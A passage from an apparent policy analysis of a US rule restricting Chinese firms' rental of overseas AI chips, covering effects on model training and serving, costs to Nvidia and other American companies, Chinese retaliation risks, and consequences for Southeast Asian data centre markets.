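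For the effect to last, the gap must also keep growing or at least hold steady. Before the rule, ServerNews relayed a South China Morning Post forecast that rented foreign capacity would rise from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That increase alone would be twice ChinaTalk's spring estimate of Chinese companies' total domestic production. Stopping this growth would probably hurt Chinese companies more than losing the chips they already rent.

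### Training and running models

Heim once suspected that the controls would affect running models more than training them. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim said that training a leading system then took about 20,000 chips, which a determined company could still get. Serving many users might take far more chips, especially as models began calculating at length before answering. Heim expected training to become a problem only once it required much larger clusters.

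In 2026, Tencent expected the reverse, that the shortage would slow training but not the running of efficient models. Serving millions of users involves many small, separate tasks that a company can spread over weaker chips. Heim's concern still applies to heavier uses, such as AI agents that work for hours on one task.

The rule may change where Chinese companies train and run their models. SemiAnalysis expects them to train more at home and run models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Until November, many did the opposite. The change would make sense because small rentals below the threshold are more useful for answering users than for training. Companies would then have to use their best domestic or imported chips for training. They could move only some of the work of running models abroad, because Chinese users' private data has to stay in China.

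### Costs for American companies and host countries

AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not ship existing orders. Banks have paused related loans, and some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

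The figure overstates the loss to American companies. Some of the business may resume once BIS grants licences, and while chips are scarce, Nvidia and Oracle can sell or rent them to other customers. A cut-off would cost the companies more if demand weakened and Chinese customers were keeping prices up.

Lost influence over technology abroad would take longer to regain. Tan reports a concern that checking every tenant will make American chips expensive to operate, leading foreign data centres to switch to Chinese chips and perhaps Chinese technical standards. The shortage of Chinese chips for export makes this unlikely for now. If Huawei's production grows as fast as it hopes, Malaysian and Indonesian operators will have a real alternative to American chips by about 2030.

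Chinese retaliation could hurt the United States more than lost sales would. In 2025 the United States extended its controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies, and China responded with sweeping limits on rare earth exports before the two sides agreed a one-year truce. China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need. Patel and colleagues add that Nvidia and AMD depend on engineers in China for some of their hardware and basic software. Supporters of a cut-off answer that it would give Washington something to trade away in such a dispute. But Washington would then have to allow rentals again, which would undo the delay to Chinese AI that these supporters want.

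Host countries lose rent, investment and some control over what happens on their territory. Tan cites a projection that the Southeast Asian data centre market will exceed $30 billion by 2030, and much of the planned capacity was for Chinese customers. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand and could take over some of the space. This would help landowners, builders and electricity suppliers, who need tenants from any country. Local cloud companies such as Indosat would still lose customers and would face stronger American competition.
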